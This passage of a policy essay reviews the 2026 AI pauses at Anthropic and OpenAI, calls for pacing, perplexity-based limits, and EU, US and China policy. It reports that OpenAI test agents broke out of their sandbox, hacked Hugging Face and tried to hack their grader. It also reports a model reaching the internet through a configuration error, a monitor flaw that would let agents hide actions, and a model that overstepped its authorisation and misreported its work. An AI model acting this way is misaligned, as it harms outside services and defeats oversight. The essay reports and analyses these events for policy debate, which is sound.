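In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Dafoe's theory would predict this, because a company that promises to stop alone has the most to lose when rivals are close behind.

In June Anthropic wrote that slowing AI would "likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively, according to Gizmodo, but it did not offer to slow down first. According to Fudan University's summary of Anthropic's reasoning, a laboratory that stopped while its competitors continued would fall behind without making the world much safer. The Internet Governance Project (2026) doubted that this would lead to any joint body if members had to share data and lose a competitive advantage.

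The European Union also moved back some of its deadlines. Its AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed them to December 2027, or in some cases August 2028. The postponement has little to do with the training of the most capable models, which other parts of the Act cover.

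Amodei called for a slowdown in September, but President Trump refused. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to keep China down. Alberto concluded that the slowdown probably wouldn't happen.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres. That was 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. This spending adds to what Hughes called momentum, since the companies will want to use what they have built.

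### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune (2026). Nobody was hurt, but Amodei points out that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Anthropic's models had also reached outside systems during tests, with less serious results.

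The table lists what the two companies held back during the year.

| 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | About four months |
| July–August | OpenAI | Some training of models meant for release | Two weeks |
| July–August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| August | Anthropic | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
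| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good |
| November | Anthropic | First stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI explained its summer pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning on the models it intended to release but continued smaller training runs. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes. OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

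The pause was a delay, but the new safeguards were closer to redirection, because they changed how OpenAI trains its models. Automated monitors now check for signs that a model is stealing data or trying to bypass its restrictions. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is a false alarm, they are supposed to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company will need that extra computing power for as long as the monitoring continues, whereas a two-week pause delays its work only once.

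Despite a first round of safeguards, a research model used a configuration error on 20 September to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet". OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

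The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI safety, had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had repaired every such flaw in its working safeguards, but the groups had not checked the repairs.

In late September, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done. OpenAI never released that version, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so customers waited between two and seven weeks longer than planned. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait,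 because businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. The withdrawal would count as redirection if the new version stays within its limits more reliably, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mainly advertises better professional work at lower cost.

### Anthropic's six weeks

At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the pretraining of its next model (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment; no accident had forced this delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement.

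Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month gap. Slowing down for that long seems to be more than the February policy required. In nine months, Anthropic had gone from saying it would not stop without a clear lead, to saying everyone should slow down together, to briefly slowing down by itself.

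Outsiders can't easily confirm any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a critic, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training start. A reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and needed its chips for the next stage anyway. Tech Trenches still believes the schedule changed, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

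The prospectus also makes the motive less clear, because it attributes the delay to the need to protect the weights, the company's most valuable property, from theft. A thief could misuse a stolen model, so protecting the weights partly meets AI Impacts' test of giving something up to spare other people harm. But Anthropic would have good reason to protect them even if it cared only about its profits.

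The delay did not interrupt sales. Anthropic released new models in September and November, and Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists OpenAI and Google models released around the same time. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day. Holding back Mythos earlier in the year probably set Anthropic back more. Amodei said the company likely gave up much of a lead of several months by doing so.

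### Calls for a speed limit

In late July more than 1,100 employees of the leading laboratories, Amodei among them, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development. One of the main complaints, according to the AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), was that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself. The biologists of 1974 had paused their own experiments when they asked others to do so, but they had much less money at stake and far fewer rivals.

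In his September essay Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was speeding up because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly aligned agents might do once they were more capable. He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
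3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

He said that pacing does not mean halting, so his plan would delay and redirect AI without requiring anyone to give it up. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman promised to do the same, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the essay.

Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In effect, he accepted the invention claim but rejected the adoption claim. But withholding a model from the public would not have prevented the incidents of July and September, which happened while OpenAI was training and testing its models. A company can also use an unreleased model to build the next one.

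Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments do, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. His view directly contradicts the steering claim. He also believes a company can start a "race to the top", because rivals copy safety practices that help it recruit good people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, so Anthropic has to race for that position and pushes others to race too. Amodei admits this tension exists.

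He still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants a law that would, among other things, limit how quickly companies can use new models to build better ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a rule that Anthropic will meanwhile try itself. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, but Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research qualifies.

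Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just one-off decisions to slow down. That requires some way to measure how fast each company is going. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested perplexity, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N words that actually came next, its perplexity is

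(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better models score lower. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing between eight equally likely words. Companies could, for example, agree on how far anyone may lower the score in a year. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and suits pretraining well. But a model can learn to hack computers in later stages of training without getting better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

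### Laws and diplomacy

AI laws so far mostly require companies to disclose information. In the United States, the states have led. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. The EU has gone further. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that make general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, and it can require them to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers allow the Commission to steer AI development, though their value depends on whether it is willing to use them against large American companies.

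Trump has refused to slow AI down, but his government has taken some steps to oversee it. In June 2026 he ordered agencies to develop a classified test for deciding which models were powerful enough for the government to examine. In late September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary, unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei wants Congress to pass a law that sets a minimum standard and lets states go further. Lotz reports that after the November elections, the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and calls for new restrictions are growing.

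In September the United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on AI. This is a modest start, because a communication channel does not necessarily slow development. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963 but kept building warheads for another two decades.

The importance of the talks depends on how long a slowdown needs to last. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. He wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing.

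ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more optimistic about acting alone. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each model back for six months, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

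Those estimates are rough, but they weaken the claim that any American slowdown gives China the lead. Even if Chinese companies did not slow down at all, Anthropic's six weeks would close about a fifth of the present gap. The estimates don't refute Lifland's argument, because a lead of six or even 14 months would not outlast a slowdown of several years.

### A later arrival or a different path

So far the pauses have mostly changed the timing of AI development. OpenAI resumed training, GPT-6.2 replaced GPT-6.1, and Anthropic plans to start its next model in January. Neither company has said it will permanently give up a capability it could build. These events are all consistent with the view of Barnett and colleagues, who expect people to delay technologies.

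A delay that recurs is different from one that happens once. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 90 days and uses each one to help build the next. Over 720 days, it would get through this many generations:

| Delay | Generations in 720 days |
|---|---|
| None | 8.0 |
| Six weeks, once | 7.5 |
| 14 days after every model | 6.9 |
| 60 days after every model | 4.8 |
| 90 days after every model | 4.0 |

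According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model to build the next. On these figures, such a law would reduce the number of model generations by 40–50%. The real effect would be smaller, because companies could do other work while they waited. But a permanent rule could still slow AI much more than all the pauses of 2026 together. If regulators adjusted the wait as they learned more, the rule would also resemble the speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend.

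There are also some signs of redirection. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without internet access and under constant monitoring, and both companies have begun letting in outside evaluators. These changes could outlast the pauses and make accidents less likely. But nobody has yet shown that changing how companies build and test their models has made the models themselves safer, and a company could reverse most of the changes if a rival got ahead.

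It is too early to tell, after only a few months, which of these developments will matter. When Ethyl suspended sales of leaded petrol in 1925, the danger might have seemed over, but sales resumed the next year. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, though as late as 1984 it might have seemed that they never would.
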